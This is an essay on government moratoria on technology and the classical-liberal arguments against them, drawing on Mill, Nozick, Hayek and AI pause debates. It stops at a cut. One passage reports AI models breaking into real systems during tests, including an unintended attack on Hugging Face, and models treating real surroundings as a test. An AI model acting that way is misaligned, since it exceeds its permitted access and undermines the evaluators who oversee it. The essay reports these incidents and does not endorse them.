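# Government moratoria on new technologies: the justifications and the liberal objection

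## What a moratorium is and why liberals presume against it

A moratorium is a legal halt to the research, development or use of a technology, intended to last until a set date or until some condition is met. The word comes from Roman law, where an imperial edict could give a debtor more time to pay. Governments have since declared moratoria on nuclear tests, commercial whaling, human cloning and genetically modified crops. *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016) compares twelve historical cases and places the moratorium midway between consent and prohibition. When a moratorium ends, the activity may resume, with or without controls, or be permanently banned.

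Classical liberals, who hold that the state should be limited and that coercion needs special justification, presume against moratoria. A moratorium stops everyone who engages in the listed activity, careful or reckless, often before any of them has hurt anyone. But some of the arguments for moratoria rest on premises that liberals share: that people may not endanger others without consent, that markets underprice catastrophic risk, and that waiting can be worthwhile when a mistake would be permanent. Whether those premises ever justify a moratorium is disputed, and the answer depends a good deal on the kind of moratorium proposed.

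Much of the current argument concerns artificial intelligence. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. On 22 October 2025 the nonprofit released a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most domains, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

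In the US Congress of 2025, "AI moratorium" meant a ten-year federal halt on state regulation of AI, rather than on AI itself. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the measure from a budget bill, leaving states free to restrict AI companies (Reuters, *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill*, 2025). Tene, in *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine*, counted more than 1,000 state bills that the measure would have stopped.

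### Bans, licences, freezes and pauses

Anyone drafting a moratorium has to decide which activities must stop, who must obey, and when the halt ends. Herzog and Parson call the last of these the termination conditions; "exit condition" is a shorter name. It can be a length of time, an outside event, or a procedure such as a majority vote at an annual meeting. Proposers are often careless about these decisions. Herzog and Parson collected eighteen proposals for a moratorium on climate engineering, which means deliberately altering the climate on a large scale to offset warming. They found that most lacked any explicit statement of what good the moratorium would do or how.

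Several other measures look like moratoria and differ in whom they bind or how they end.

| Measure | Who has to stop | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | Everyone under the law who does the listed activity | A date, a finding or a decision, set in advance |
| Ban | The same people | Nothing planned; lawmakers would have to repeal it |
| Licensing rule | Anyone without a permit | Each applicant's own approval |
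| Funding freeze | Those who depend on the funder's money | The funder's decision |
| Voluntary pause | Those who agree to it | Their own choice |

A moratorium is hardest to distinguish from a ban. The signatories of the October 2025 statement wanted a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, called this a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause proposed in 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called it a moratorium. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who also signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures (quoted in Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).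 The statement describes a moratorium, since it sets conditions for lifting the prohibition. But it doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists have reached consensus, and a company that cannot tell how the halt would end has little reason to treat it differently from a ban.

A licensing rule also forbids an activity first and permits it later, but each applicant can earn its own permission. Under a moratorium, even the most careful firm must wait until the exit condition is met. This difference matters greatly to liberals because a licence at least depends on what the individual has done. However, an agency that never grants a permit has imposed a moratorium without announcing one. Lawmakers can also combine the measures. The Sanders-Casar bill contains a permanent ban, a pause until a new agency writes rules, and a requirement for federal approval before deployment, according to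 Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

Liberals object less to funding freezes, since a government that declines to pay for research has not forbidden it. For the same reason, a freeze is a weaker restraint, because research can continue with other money. Herzog and Parson note that research funders avoided large commitments to climate engineering, but a few small experiments went ahead on private or unrestricted money, helped by unclear rules and some concealment of intentions.

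Liberals have no objection to a voluntary pause, because it involves no coercion. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a reply to the 2023 letter, starts from the premise that companies and universities have a right to set their own pace on AI, and that the trouble begins when government sets it for them. The letter's signatories had asked for a voluntary pause first, with a government moratorium as the fallback if the laboratories did not act quickly. Arms-control specialists use the word "moratorium" more loosely. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy defines it as a state's voluntary suspension of specific military activities, and RSIS (2024) gives the American halt on direct-ascent anti-satellite tests as an example. A government that gives up its own missile tests is restraining itself, so the presumption in favour of private citizens' liberty hardly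 applies.

### Research, development or deployment

A moratorium on research affects scientists, and it comes closest to restricting inquiry and speech. A moratorium on development affects the firms that build the technology and their investors. A moratorium on deployment affects sellers and also customers, who may lose something they already use.

All eighteen climate-engineering proposals covered large-scale deployment. The strictest would have suspended even the smallest field experiments, and some were worded vaguely enough to include laboratory work and computer models. Herzog and Parson point out that some proposers tried to separate harmless research from research meant to build an operational capability, but gave little guidance on how an official would tell them apart. That distinction requires the state to judge a scientist's purpose, which a liberal will dislike more than a limit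 on the size of an experiment.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) distinguishes three stages at which authorities may need the capacity to restrict AI: training, in which developers build a model from data; post-training, in which they refine it; and inference, the running of a finished model. Limits on research into better algorithms might have to follow. Once a dangerous system exists, stopping new training runs does little about it, so authorities have to restrict inference, and therefore the people using the system.

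A halt on deployment can affect people it does not target. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including American customers who had done nothing to prompt the order. Full access returned on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter against the safeguard bypass that the government cited. The directive remains unpublished. Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

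Some proposals would restrict a technology's inputs. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in March, would halt construction of new data centers until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI. It would first affect builders and landowners, few of whom train AI models.

### The presumption and its limits

In American usage, a "liberal" is usually someone on the left who is fairly comfortable with regulation. The older, classical sense is nearly the opposite. Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’* quotes Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who calls himself both a "classical liberal" and a conservative, describing the state as "a kind of tragic necessity, something we must merely tolerate". Libertarians hold a stricter form of this view.

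The presumption of liberty follows from this attitude: whoever wants to restrict an action must justify the restriction. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this rule to AI. It argues that the burden of proof lies with those who want a pause, because governments do not pause most new technologies, and that they should ask for one only if the benefits would clearly and significantly outweigh the costs.

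The first step is weaker than it looks, because the fact that governments leave most technologies alone doesn't settle whether this one is like the rest. Liberals have a better reason to place the burden of proof on supporters of a moratorium, which is that coercion is itself wrong unless something excuses it. The second step is a separate claim about how much proof is enough, and one can accept the burden and still reject the margin. Suppose a halt reduces welfare by 1 unit and has a 5 percent chance of preventing a loss of 100. Its expected benefit is 5 units, well above the 1 unit lost. But someone who requires proof that the disaster would probably have happened will never approve it. When harms are unlikely but enormous, the choice of standard can determine the decision before anyone examines the technology.

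The traditional ground for rebutting the presumption is the harm principle, which John Stuart Mill set out in *On Liberty* (1859). It holds that society may use power against a person's will only to prevent harm to others. Economists add the idea of an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and isn't reflected in its price, like the smoke that a factory's neighbours breathe. An externality gives the state a reason to consider intervening, but intervention may make matters worse because officials lack knowledge or have poor incentives, a problem economists call government failure. For instance, an official who approves a harmful product can expect blame, while one who blocks a useful product seldom hears from the people it would have helped.

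Liberals usually contrast their position with the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require action against a serious threat before anyone has proved that the threat exists. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Thierer, 2022) cites the version from a 1998 conference at Wingspread, Wisconsin, which calls for precautionary measures against threats to health or the environment even where science has not fully established cause and effect. In Thierer's own, harsher summary, the principle means that innovators may have to wait until they can prove their work will cause no theoretical harm. The Wingspread version does not go that far, and it leaves open which measures to take, so a person could accept it and ask only for warning labels or more testing.

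Thierer favors permissionless innovation over precaution. By default, people may try new technology without prior approval, and society deals with harms as they appear. But he writes that the most extreme controls are in order when the potential harms are highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic "or directly threatening to life and limb", and he thinks autonomous weapons already qualify. How strict this test is depends on the "or". If any one item is enough, an irreversible catastrophe that is merely possible would pass. If a harm needs most of them, very few new technologies could ever qualify, since nobody can show in advance that an unprecedented harm is highly probable.

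### Four questions for any halt

A liberal can use these ideas to set four tests for a proposed moratorium. A moratorium that fails the first has no liberal defence, and the other three are largely matters of degree.

1. Does the activity wrong or endanger other people? A test pilot who risks only her own life gives the state no grounds to stop her. Most of the difficulty is in the word "endanger", because a risk may never turn into an injury and nearly everything people do puts some risk on somebody.

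2. Can courts and markets deal with it? Thierer lists the tools that already exist, among them lawsuits for damages, class actions, product recalls and consumer-protection law, and he generally prefers remedies after the fact to restraints beforehand. They presuppose that somebody survives to sue and somebody else can pay. *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI* points to the limiting case: an insurer would happily sell cheap cover against the end of the world, knowing that it would never have to pay a claim.

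3. Will the time gained be useful? The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted laboratories and outside experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols. Brookings predicted that as the deadline came near, some people would want an extension, others an end to the halt and still others a new set of rules, and that companies could not plan around the uncertainty. Advocates of longer halts can be vaguer. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the question of what to do during a long moratorium "can mostly be pushed to the future", partly because many more people would be working on it by then. Perhaps so, but a liberal who has to justify the coercion now will want to know what it is buying.

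4. Do the costs, enforcement included, stay below those of milder measures? Brookings doubted that the US government could even draw up a list of the companies and universities that would have to certify their compliance. Milder rules are not always much cheaper to enforce, however. *The Closing Window* (2026) makes the case that slowing or steering AI development takes largely the same infrastructure as halting it, because in each case a government has to monitor who is training what. The overlap is smaller for rules that rest on legal liability or on companies' own safety reports, which may not need comprehensive monitoring of training. So the comparison can come out differently depending on which milder measure the halt is up against.

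## The liberal case against halting a technology

Liberals who oppose moratoria usually draw on four arguments, often without distinguishing them. These concern what anyone can know about a technology in advance, how people learn to make it safe, what officials and companies stand to gain from a halt, and when the law should step in. Separating them is useful because a danger that refutes one argument may not refute another.

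### Nobody can foresee which uses will matter

The economist Friedrich Hayek rested his case for freedom mainly on human ignorance. Nobody knows everything our welfare depends on, he argued in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), so a society does better to let many people try many things and keep what works. If some people did know that much, there would be little need for liberty, since they could tell the rest of us what to do. He concluded that freedom could not be conditional on proof that its results would be good, because its most valuable uses are often ones nobody predicted. A freedom that one person in a million exercises may benefit everyone else more than a freedom they all use.

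Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places and never reaches a central office. Dickinson applies this to technology law in *Law Proofing the Future*, arguing that legislators have to guess the pace and path of innovation and write rules while the issues are still changing. The internet is the usual example. A Washington Examiner article points out that thirty years ago no lawmaker or regulator expected it to produce large e-commerce markets or a mass of small online businesses. Law & Liberty's *AI in a Free Society* accuses AI regulators of a "fatal conceit", a phrase from the title of Hayek's last book, for trying to design the outcome of a technology before it has developed.

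That charge fits a detailed rulebook better than a moratorium, because a government that stops an activity isn't designing much. But a halt has a Hayekian drawback, because it ends the experiments that would have shown people which uses were worth having. No estimate of the losses can include uses that nobody has thought of.

A newer version of the argument is about measuring danger. Ibrahim (2026), in *Half the public wants to pause AI*, an article for the libertarian magazine Reason, asks why regulators should be better at measuring catastrophic risk when AI companies struggle to do it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) confirms the difficulty, reporting that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control or recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to build better AI). The federal framework that the paper criticises would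 leave a government centre to develop these methods later, together with the firms the centre is supposed to assess.

The lack of a way to measure safety counts more heavily against a licensing rule than against a moratorium. A licensing agency has to judge each system, so it can't do its job without a way of measuring. A legislature can begin a halt without measurements, and may even cite their absence as its reason. But if the halt lasts until someone finds the technology safe, and nobody knows how to establish that, the moratorium becomes a ban.

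Both sides are also uncertain about a technology's effects. In *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, Thierer, Castillo O’Sullivan and Russell observe that there are natural limits to forecasting AI and that the harms people fear may never happen. The same limits apply to forecasts that the harms will be mild, and to the "incredible array of promising applications" they expect.

### Safety through trial and error

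People may be able to find and fix a technology's dangers even if nobody can predict them. Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, developed this idea in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He distinguished anticipation, preventing a danger before it appears, from resilience, the capacity to cope with dangers that do appear and recover from them. Anticipation makes sense when the danger is well understood. When it isn't, a society that spends heavily on guarding against the wrong threats has less left to deal with the dangers that do appear.

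Wildavsky objected mainly to the demand for "trial without error", under which nobody may try anything until someone has shown that it can do no harm. Since people usually learn about harm by trying things, the demand stops both trials and the discovery of safer methods. He added that the same object tends to carry both danger and safety. A vaccine may injure a few of the people who take it and protect all the others, so a government that forbids it also takes a risk.

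Adam Thierer defends permissionless innovation as the default rule for policy. The economist John Cochrane gave an example in July 2026 on a podcast from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. Early aeroplanes were dangerous, he said, but no regulator told Orville Wright where to put the flaps, and people fixed problems as they came up. The US government did license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate crashes from 1926, but learning from crashes did not require grounding all aircraft.

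Supporters of a pause often say that it would give institutions time to catch up. Koopman and Frazier, in *data center myopathy*, reply that people can only design institutions for a technology they understand, and that they only come to understand it by building and deploying it. This seems overstated, because researchers could still learn a good deal from existing AI models during a halt on training new ones. The objection would apply much more strongly to a halt that also covered research.

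The most detailed application to AI is Londoño (2026), *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, which Cato published in August. Senator Bernie Sanders had asked three AI companies to pause, citing tests in which models got into real computer systems. Londoño blames the testers in the Anthropic and Meta cases, who had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. He regards OpenAI's case as more serious. Its model carried out a more complex attack than the testers had intended, against Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But both companies contained the attack and learned from it, and Londoño wants evaluators to use it as a blueprint for better test environments.

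Sanders also makes Wildavsky's point that the same technology can bring both danger and safety. He argues that defenders would lose their lead if frontier development paused, because attackers can make up for a weaker model with more labour. His other example was a set of viruses that scientists had synthesised with the help of AI to kill drug-resistant bacteria.

This is a persuasive description of how engineers improve containment, but it explains less well what went wrong. In its own assessment of the incidents, published in September, Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A better-configured test would have prevented the break-ins without changing that tendency. Londoño's answer about the viruses also does not address whether similar methods could produce something that infects people.

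### Blame and profit

Liberals also doubt that officials would make good use of the power to halt a technology. The best-known evidence comes from medicine. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress required drug manufacturers to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and to get the regulator's approval before selling it. Previously, they could start selling a drug if the regulator did not object in time.

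The economist Sam Peltzman evaluated these amendments in 1973. He used earlier data to estimate how many new drugs companies would have introduced under the old rules, and compared that estimate with the actual number. Introductions had fallen from roughly 40 a year to about 16, and he attributed the drop to the law. He found little sign that the law had spared patients many useless drugs. He calculated that it hurt consumers as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug purchases would have.

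The number of new drugs had started to fall before the 1962 law, and it fell in Britain too, so the law probably doesn't explain the whole decline. It is harder to dispute that regulators are blamed more for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a useful one, which gives them a reason to delay. Frances Kelsey, the official who kept thalidomide off the American market, received a deserved medal from President Kennedy, but reviewers are rarely blamed when a patient dies for lack of a drug still under review.

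Thierer and Castillo O'Sullivan, in *Counterpoint*, estimate the number of such unseen victims. They say that slow approval of misoprostol, an ulcer drug, led to up to 15,000 deaths in the 1980s. For driverless cars, they cite a model in which a regulatory delay of 5 percent leads to 15,500 additional road deaths and a delay of 25 percent to 112,400. The road figures are projections that depend on how much safer the cars turn out to be. Even so, they show why a liberal won't accept "let's wait and be safe" as a neutral position. A moratorium would also have blocked every new drug, while the 1962 law was only a licensing rule that some drugs got through each year.

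However, the same incentives can make officials too relaxed. They fear harms that voters can see and trace to them. A disaster that is unlikely in any one year will probably not happen before the next election, and most of its victims may live in other countries, so officials have little to gain by preventing it. Peltzman's reasoning suggests that governments will be too strict about ordinary products and possibly too lax about rare catastrophes.

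Companies have their own reasons to want restrictions. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described a pattern he called "bootleggers and Baptists", after the laws that closed American liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to act, while bootleggers profited because their legal competitors had to close. Dickinson cites a recent example, Mississippi's law requiring social media platforms to verify their users' ages. Bluesky, a small platform, stopped operating in the state, but larger rivals could afford to comply.

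Cochrane suspects something similar in AI. He argues that a company that has put $100 billion into a model that will be outdated in about six months has every reason to want protection from newcomers. In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, Thierer describes AI companies trying to use the law to dig a "regulatory moat" around themselves.

Yandle's pattern suggests examining a particular proposal by asking who could still sell what while it was in force. If a government stopped the training of new AI models but left existing ones on the market, today's leaders would keep their customers and no rival could overtake them. A cap on capability would let laggards catch up to the cap while the leaders waited. If the government also stopped companies from running advanced models, the leaders would lose the most. The suspicion that a moratorium serves incumbents is therefore strongest when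 it exempts products already on sale, though even then it doesn't prove the Baptists wrong.

### A market failure is not enough

These doubts about government support a more general rule, that showing a market works badly is not enough to show that the state should step in. Cochrane writes that economists normally require advocates of regulation to document a market failure, show how a regulation could fix it, and consider how the regulation itself might fail. He was criticising a letter from economists who wanted policymakers to "steer" AI, and he complained that they had not taken even the first step. In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz called the corresponding mistake the "nirvana" approach, in which a critic compares a real market with an ideal government and prefers the government.

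Suppose the halt in the earlier example, which costs 1 unit and averts a 5 percent chance of losing 100, also costs half a unit to enforce. It is still worthwhile, because it averts an expected loss of 5 units at a total cost of 1.5. But if it removed only a tenth of the danger, perhaps because the work moved abroad or resumed later unchanged, it would avert an expected loss of only half a unit and do more harm than good. With these numbers, a halt has to remove at least 30 percent of the danger to be worthwhile. Advocates of a moratorium often put most of their effort into showing that the danger is large, but Cochrane's rule also requires an estimate of how much of it the halt would remove.

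But the rule requires a comparison between two imperfect arrangements, so it doesn't favour inaction. An opponent of a moratorium who lists the failings of government without estimating those of the market makes the reverse of the mistake Demsetz described.

### Punishing harm after the fact

Many liberals also think the law should generally intervene only after someone has done wrong. Dickinson defends what he calls general-purpose law: compensation for injuries, freedom of contract, due process and criminal penalties, none of which is specific to a technology. Courts can apply such rules to inventions that no legislator had heard of, since "fraud is still fraud," as he writes, and the rules treat everyone alike. A statute written for one technology tends to go out of date. Revising a regulation has become so slow and legally risky that agencies put it off, which lawyers call ossification.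 A moratorium's exit condition could therefore become outdated as the technology changes, with no official willing to revise it.

The objection to prior restraint is strongest where speech is involved. In 1983 the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool proposed rules for electronic communication that Law & Liberty now recommends for AI. Under those rules, enforcement should come after the fact, and the would-be regulator should bear the burden of proof. Cochrane gives a practical reason. Chatbots pass on human knowledge, and he expects a regulator who had to approve each model before release to begin by asking it about a disputed election or Tiananmen Square. That is a serious worry about approving models people talk to, but it has much less force against a limit on, say, the computing power used in training, which applies regardless of what the model would later output.

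Liberal law has always prevented some harms as well as punishing them afterwards. The police can stop a drunk driver before he hits anyone. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek accepted that a state could prohibit certain poisonous substances or demand precautions in their use. He wanted rules that were general, known in advance and the same for everybody, and he distrusted official discretion. By that standard a moratorium can look better than a licensing system, because it applies the same rule to every firm, while licensing officials decide case by case and can favour their friends. A moratorium loses this advantage if officials can grant exemptions or decide when it ends on grounds that nobody can check.

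### Cato and Reason in September 2026

That month, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI was advancing faster than people's ability to control it. In a poll of six Western countries that Ibrahim reports, 48 percent of American respondents supported a pause in developing more advanced AI, and 78 percent saw some risk that it could destroy humanity. Sanders and Casar also introduced their bill that month, and Reason had its own objections to it.

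John Stossel made the general case against halting a technology in his Reason column of 16 September. Amodei had proposed independent evaluators inside his company, international coordination and federal regulation, and Stossel noted that the regulation would also slow Amodei's competitors. "Has that ever worked? I don't think so," he wrote. He quoted the author Alex Epstein, who accused AI's opponents of denying its benefits, exaggerating its hazards and ignoring ways to solve them. Epstein gave the example of a teacher who spends half her time grading and could hand that work to AI. Stossel added that data centres accounted for 0.04 percent of American water use in 2024, and that automation never brought the 15 percent unemployment that people once predicted. He also feared that China would carry on while American companies slowed down.

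These are decent answers to worries about water and jobs, but they don't address the danger Amodei had written about. On that, Stossel says only that AI might decide humans are in the way and kill them, and that specialists think this is possible but not likely. That is a large concession, because "not likely" could mean one chance in ten or one in a million, and the case for a halt is much stronger at one in ten.

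Cato's contributors mostly pointed to alternatives. Huddleston (2026), in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, argued that people have found better ways to handle such concerns than shutting down innovation. In October Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed a voluntary agreement between the White House and leading AI companies as in many ways a positive step. Schlott (2026), in *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It*, reacted more instinctively, distrusting any issue about which everyone suddenly becomes "very populist and passionate". Public enthusiasm is a fair reason to read a bill carefully, but it is little evidence about the technology.

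In Ibrahim's poll, 51 percent of Americans thought that industry leaders who warn of extinction really believe it. They may be right, but the charge that AI companies are acting as Yandle's bootleggers could still hold, since a company can sincerely fear a technology and also prefer the rule that hurts its rivals most. Londoño says that the potential for loss of control should be taken seriously. He and Stossel both accept that something could go badly wrong, so their case depends on people being able to correct the mistake in time.

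### Errors that nobody survives

Trial and error works when people can learn from a mistake and do better on the next attempt. They can't do that if the first mistake kills everyone who could have learned from it. The philosopher Robert Goodin raised a related objection to nuclear power in 1980, arguing that trial and error was suitable only where errors would be small and people could quickly recognise and correct them. Wildavsky answered in *Searching for Safety* that refusing a trial also has victims. This is a good reply for most technologies, but it is weaker when the possible loss includes everything that later trials could have gained.

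A good record is also limited evidence that the risks were small. Koopman and Frazier say that those who called for pauses have "been wrong six times over". If each of the six occasions had carried a 10 percent chance of disaster, the chance of getting through all of them would still have been about 53 percent (0.9 to the sixth power), so six false alarms in a row would not be surprising even if the risk had been serious each time. The record counts against anyone who predicted disaster with confidence, but much less against someone who thought it merely possible.

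Thierer allows for cases like this. But his 2022 essay joined the criteria with "or", while in the R Street interview he joins them with "and", so that a harm must be highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic all at once. The Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026) reports that in September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that people building advanced AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, agreed with the warning and estimated the danger at above 10 percent. If he is right, the harm would be irreversible, catastrophic and arguably immediate, but not "highly probable", so the exception wouldn't apply under the stricter wording.

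The worse and more permanent a harm is, the less likely it needs to be before precaution makes sense. Nobody would board an aircraft with a 10 percent chance of crashing, even though a crash would not be highly probable. A checklist in which every item is compulsory seems wrong because it can't reflect this. *Counterpoint* comes closer. In it, Thierer and Castillo O'Sullivan name "killer robots" and "other existential threats" as cases that may need control, though they ask that the threat be "true and immediate".

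A liberal can accept the exception and deny that AI falls under it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI's large economic and social effects will take decades because people adopt new methods slowly. If so, there will be time to notice and correct errors, and Wildavsky's argument applies in full. But slow adoption protects only against harms that result from adoption. The break-ins that Sanders cited did little damage, but they happened during testing, which shows that a model can cause trouble outside the laboratory before customers rely on it. Much of the disagreement between liberals and supporters of a halt is therefore about facts, particularly how fast a bad outcome could unfold, and rather little is about the value of liberty.

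If a technology does pose a danger that falls under the exception, the argument from trial and error and the preference for punishing harm afterwards both fail for that danger. They still hold for everything else the technology does, so a government could not cite the risk of extinction as a reason to stop a hospital from using software that reads X-rays. Hayek's argument would partly support a halt, because he valued freedom for keeping discovery going, and a catastrophe that ended discovery would be the worst outcome by his own standard.

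Almost all the doubts about officials and companies still apply when the danger is extinction. Such a danger doesn't make regulators better informed or lobbyists less self-interested, and it may tempt a government to keep emergency powers longer than it needs them. Thierer's exception also permits only "some sort of variant of the precautionary principle", and a total halt is the most severe variant. Supporters of a halt would still have to show that it removes enough of the danger to justify the losses it causes, and that someone other than its beneficiaries will decide when it ends.

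## Risks imposed on others without their consent

A company that builds something dangerous is exercising its own liberty, but liberals do not think liberty includes killing other people. A dangerous project may hurt nobody, however, which makes it hard to decide when the state may intervene. If rights protect people only against actual harm, the state has to wait until the harm happens, but if they protect people against any chance of harm, it can stop almost any activity.

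### Mill's bridge and Mill's poisons

In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill treated it as undisputed that a government may take precautions against crimes and accidents as well as punish people afterwards. But he thought officials were far more likely to abuse the power to prevent than the power to punish, because almost any legitimate freedom makes some crime easier. A government that wanted to forbid kitchen knives or private letters, for example, could truthfully argue that they help some criminals.

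Suppose someone starts to cross a bridge that officials know to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill says that an officer may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the officer should warn him and let him go, because only the traveller can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the danger.

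Poisons endanger people other than the buyer. If people used them only for murder, Mill would have let the state ban their manufacture and sale, but a ban would also prevent their useful purposes. He accepted a warning label but rejected a rule that every buyer must have a doctor's certificate, because it would make poison expensive for honest users and sometimes impossible to get. Instead he proposed a register, in which the seller would record the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. A buyer without a prescription might also have to bring a witness. This would hardly inconvenience honest buyers, but a poisoner would find it much harder to escape detection.

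A poison register works because a poisoner usually kills a few people and knows that the police will investigate. It would do little against a product that could also kill the investigators, or to deter a maker who intends no harm and so doesn't fear being caught for a crime.

The bridge example is limited too, because the traveller risks only his own life. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. His passengers can refuse. If he drove at the gap without asking them, a warning would be no use to them, and Mill's reason for leaving the traveller alone would not apply.

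Mill also considered trade a social act that society could in principle control, and he defended free trade mainly because it produced good, cheap products. He objected to banning poison because the ban infringed the buyer's liberty, not the seller's. On this view, people who want to use a technology have the best complaint against a moratorium, and the company's lost business matters much less.

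### Nozick on paying for the risk

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick makes the best-known attempt to fit risk into a theory of natural rights. He pictures each person as surrounded by a boundary that others need consent to cross. He then asks why the law should forbid any crossing, when it could let people cross if they paid full compensation, enough to leave the victim no worse off.

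One reason to prohibit risky acts, rather than allow them with compensation, is that money may be unable to make up for some injuries, perhaps most obviously death. Another is the fear that allowing such acts would cause. Nozick imagines a man who hears that someone broke an arm in a fall and collected $2,000, and thinks it a fair bargain. If a stranger then told the man, "I might break your arm next month, and I'll pay you $2,000 if I do," he would spend the month jumping at noises. Even if the stranger compensated everyone he attacked, nobody would compensate the others for having been afraid.

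Nozick also objects that full compensation is only the least the victim would have accepted. A rule that lets people infringe others' rights as long as they pay it therefore amounts to a forced sale in which the buyer keeps the whole gain. The person who owes the compensation may also turn out not to have the money.

Forbidding every act that crosses the boundary set by another person's rights without that person's consent would be too strict. People cause accidents without meaning to, so they would live in constant fear of punishment. Sometimes nobody can ask for consent, because nobody knows who the victim will be. Trains and mines put passers-by at some risk, and Nozick points out that the risk could equal that of a compulsory game of Russian roulette played with enough empty chambers. Society allows the trains but forbids the roulette because only the trains are useful.

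Nozick considers a rule under which imposing a risk violates someone's rights if the probability of the harm, multiplied by its size, reaches a fixed value. The worse the harm, the lower the probability needed. But natural-rights theorists think stealing a penny violates rights, so the fixed value can't be more than a penny. If a life is worth $10 million, nobody could then do anything that gave a stranger a one-in-a-billion chance of dying. A person who drove down the same street every day would probably exceed that within a year. Nozick could not find a principled place to draw the line, and he thought nobody else had either.

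Robert Nozick considered several imperfect options. The state could forbid a risky act, permit it if the actor compensated whoever was actually hurt, or permit it if he compensated everyone he put at risk. Paying everyone at risk seemed the fairest where the risk itself wronged people, but calculating and making all those payments would cost an enormous amount. The legal scholar Charles Fried had suggested a cheaper arrangement, in which people let one another impose the normal risks of life because each gains as much freedom as he gives up. Nozick noted that this is unfair to children who die before they can impose any risks.

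### What the state would owe a halted company

Forbidding a risky act also harms people, since many of those it restricts would never have hurt anyone. Nozick's example is an epileptic who might drive all his life without an accident. If other people bar him from driving to protect themselves, Nozick thinks they must compensate him for the disadvantage, perhaps by paying for taxis. If the extra safety is worth less to the public than the disadvantage is to those restricted, the public will not want to pay this compensation, and the prohibition should not go ahead.

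Nozick does not think everyone who is forbidden to do something risky is owed compensation. People who stop a man from playing Russian roulette on them owe him nothing. Nozick also asks whether neighbours who prevent a manufacturer from using a very risky but efficient process must make up his lost profits, and answers, "Surely not." Compensation depends on whether the prohibition leaves someone disadvantaged compared with people in normal circumstances, and a manufacturer who falls back on his second-best business is in much the same position as everyone else. If the dangerous process were his only way to earn a living, he might deserve some compensation.

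An AI company that could still sell its existing models but not train new ones would be in the manufacturer's position, and the public would not owe it the profits it had hoped to make. A start-up with no other product would have a somewhat better claim to compensation, though its engineers could presumably find other work. Customers would come closest to the epileptic driver's position if a halt also took away tools they used in ordinary life, such as a model that reads letters aloud to a blind person. So Nozick's rule would require little compensation for a halt on development but might require a great deal for a halt on use.

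Nozick conceded that much depends on how the activity is described. Few people build frontier AI, but a company's lawyers would describe that work as earning a living, which nearly everyone does.

Stricter libertarians reject the whole scheme. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that rights lose their central place once a payment can excuse crossing a boundary without consent. He adds that nobody can know the right payment without a free bargain, and that Nozick would count an offer as sufficient even if the other person refused it. By that standard, a company forced to close a project would count as compensated even if it sent back the government's cheque and never agreed to the closure. The objection is serious for those who think, as Warren does, that believers in natural rights should doubt whether any state is justified.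 It has less force for classical liberals, who already accept police and courts that taxpayers did not individually agree to fund.

### Rothbard's overt act

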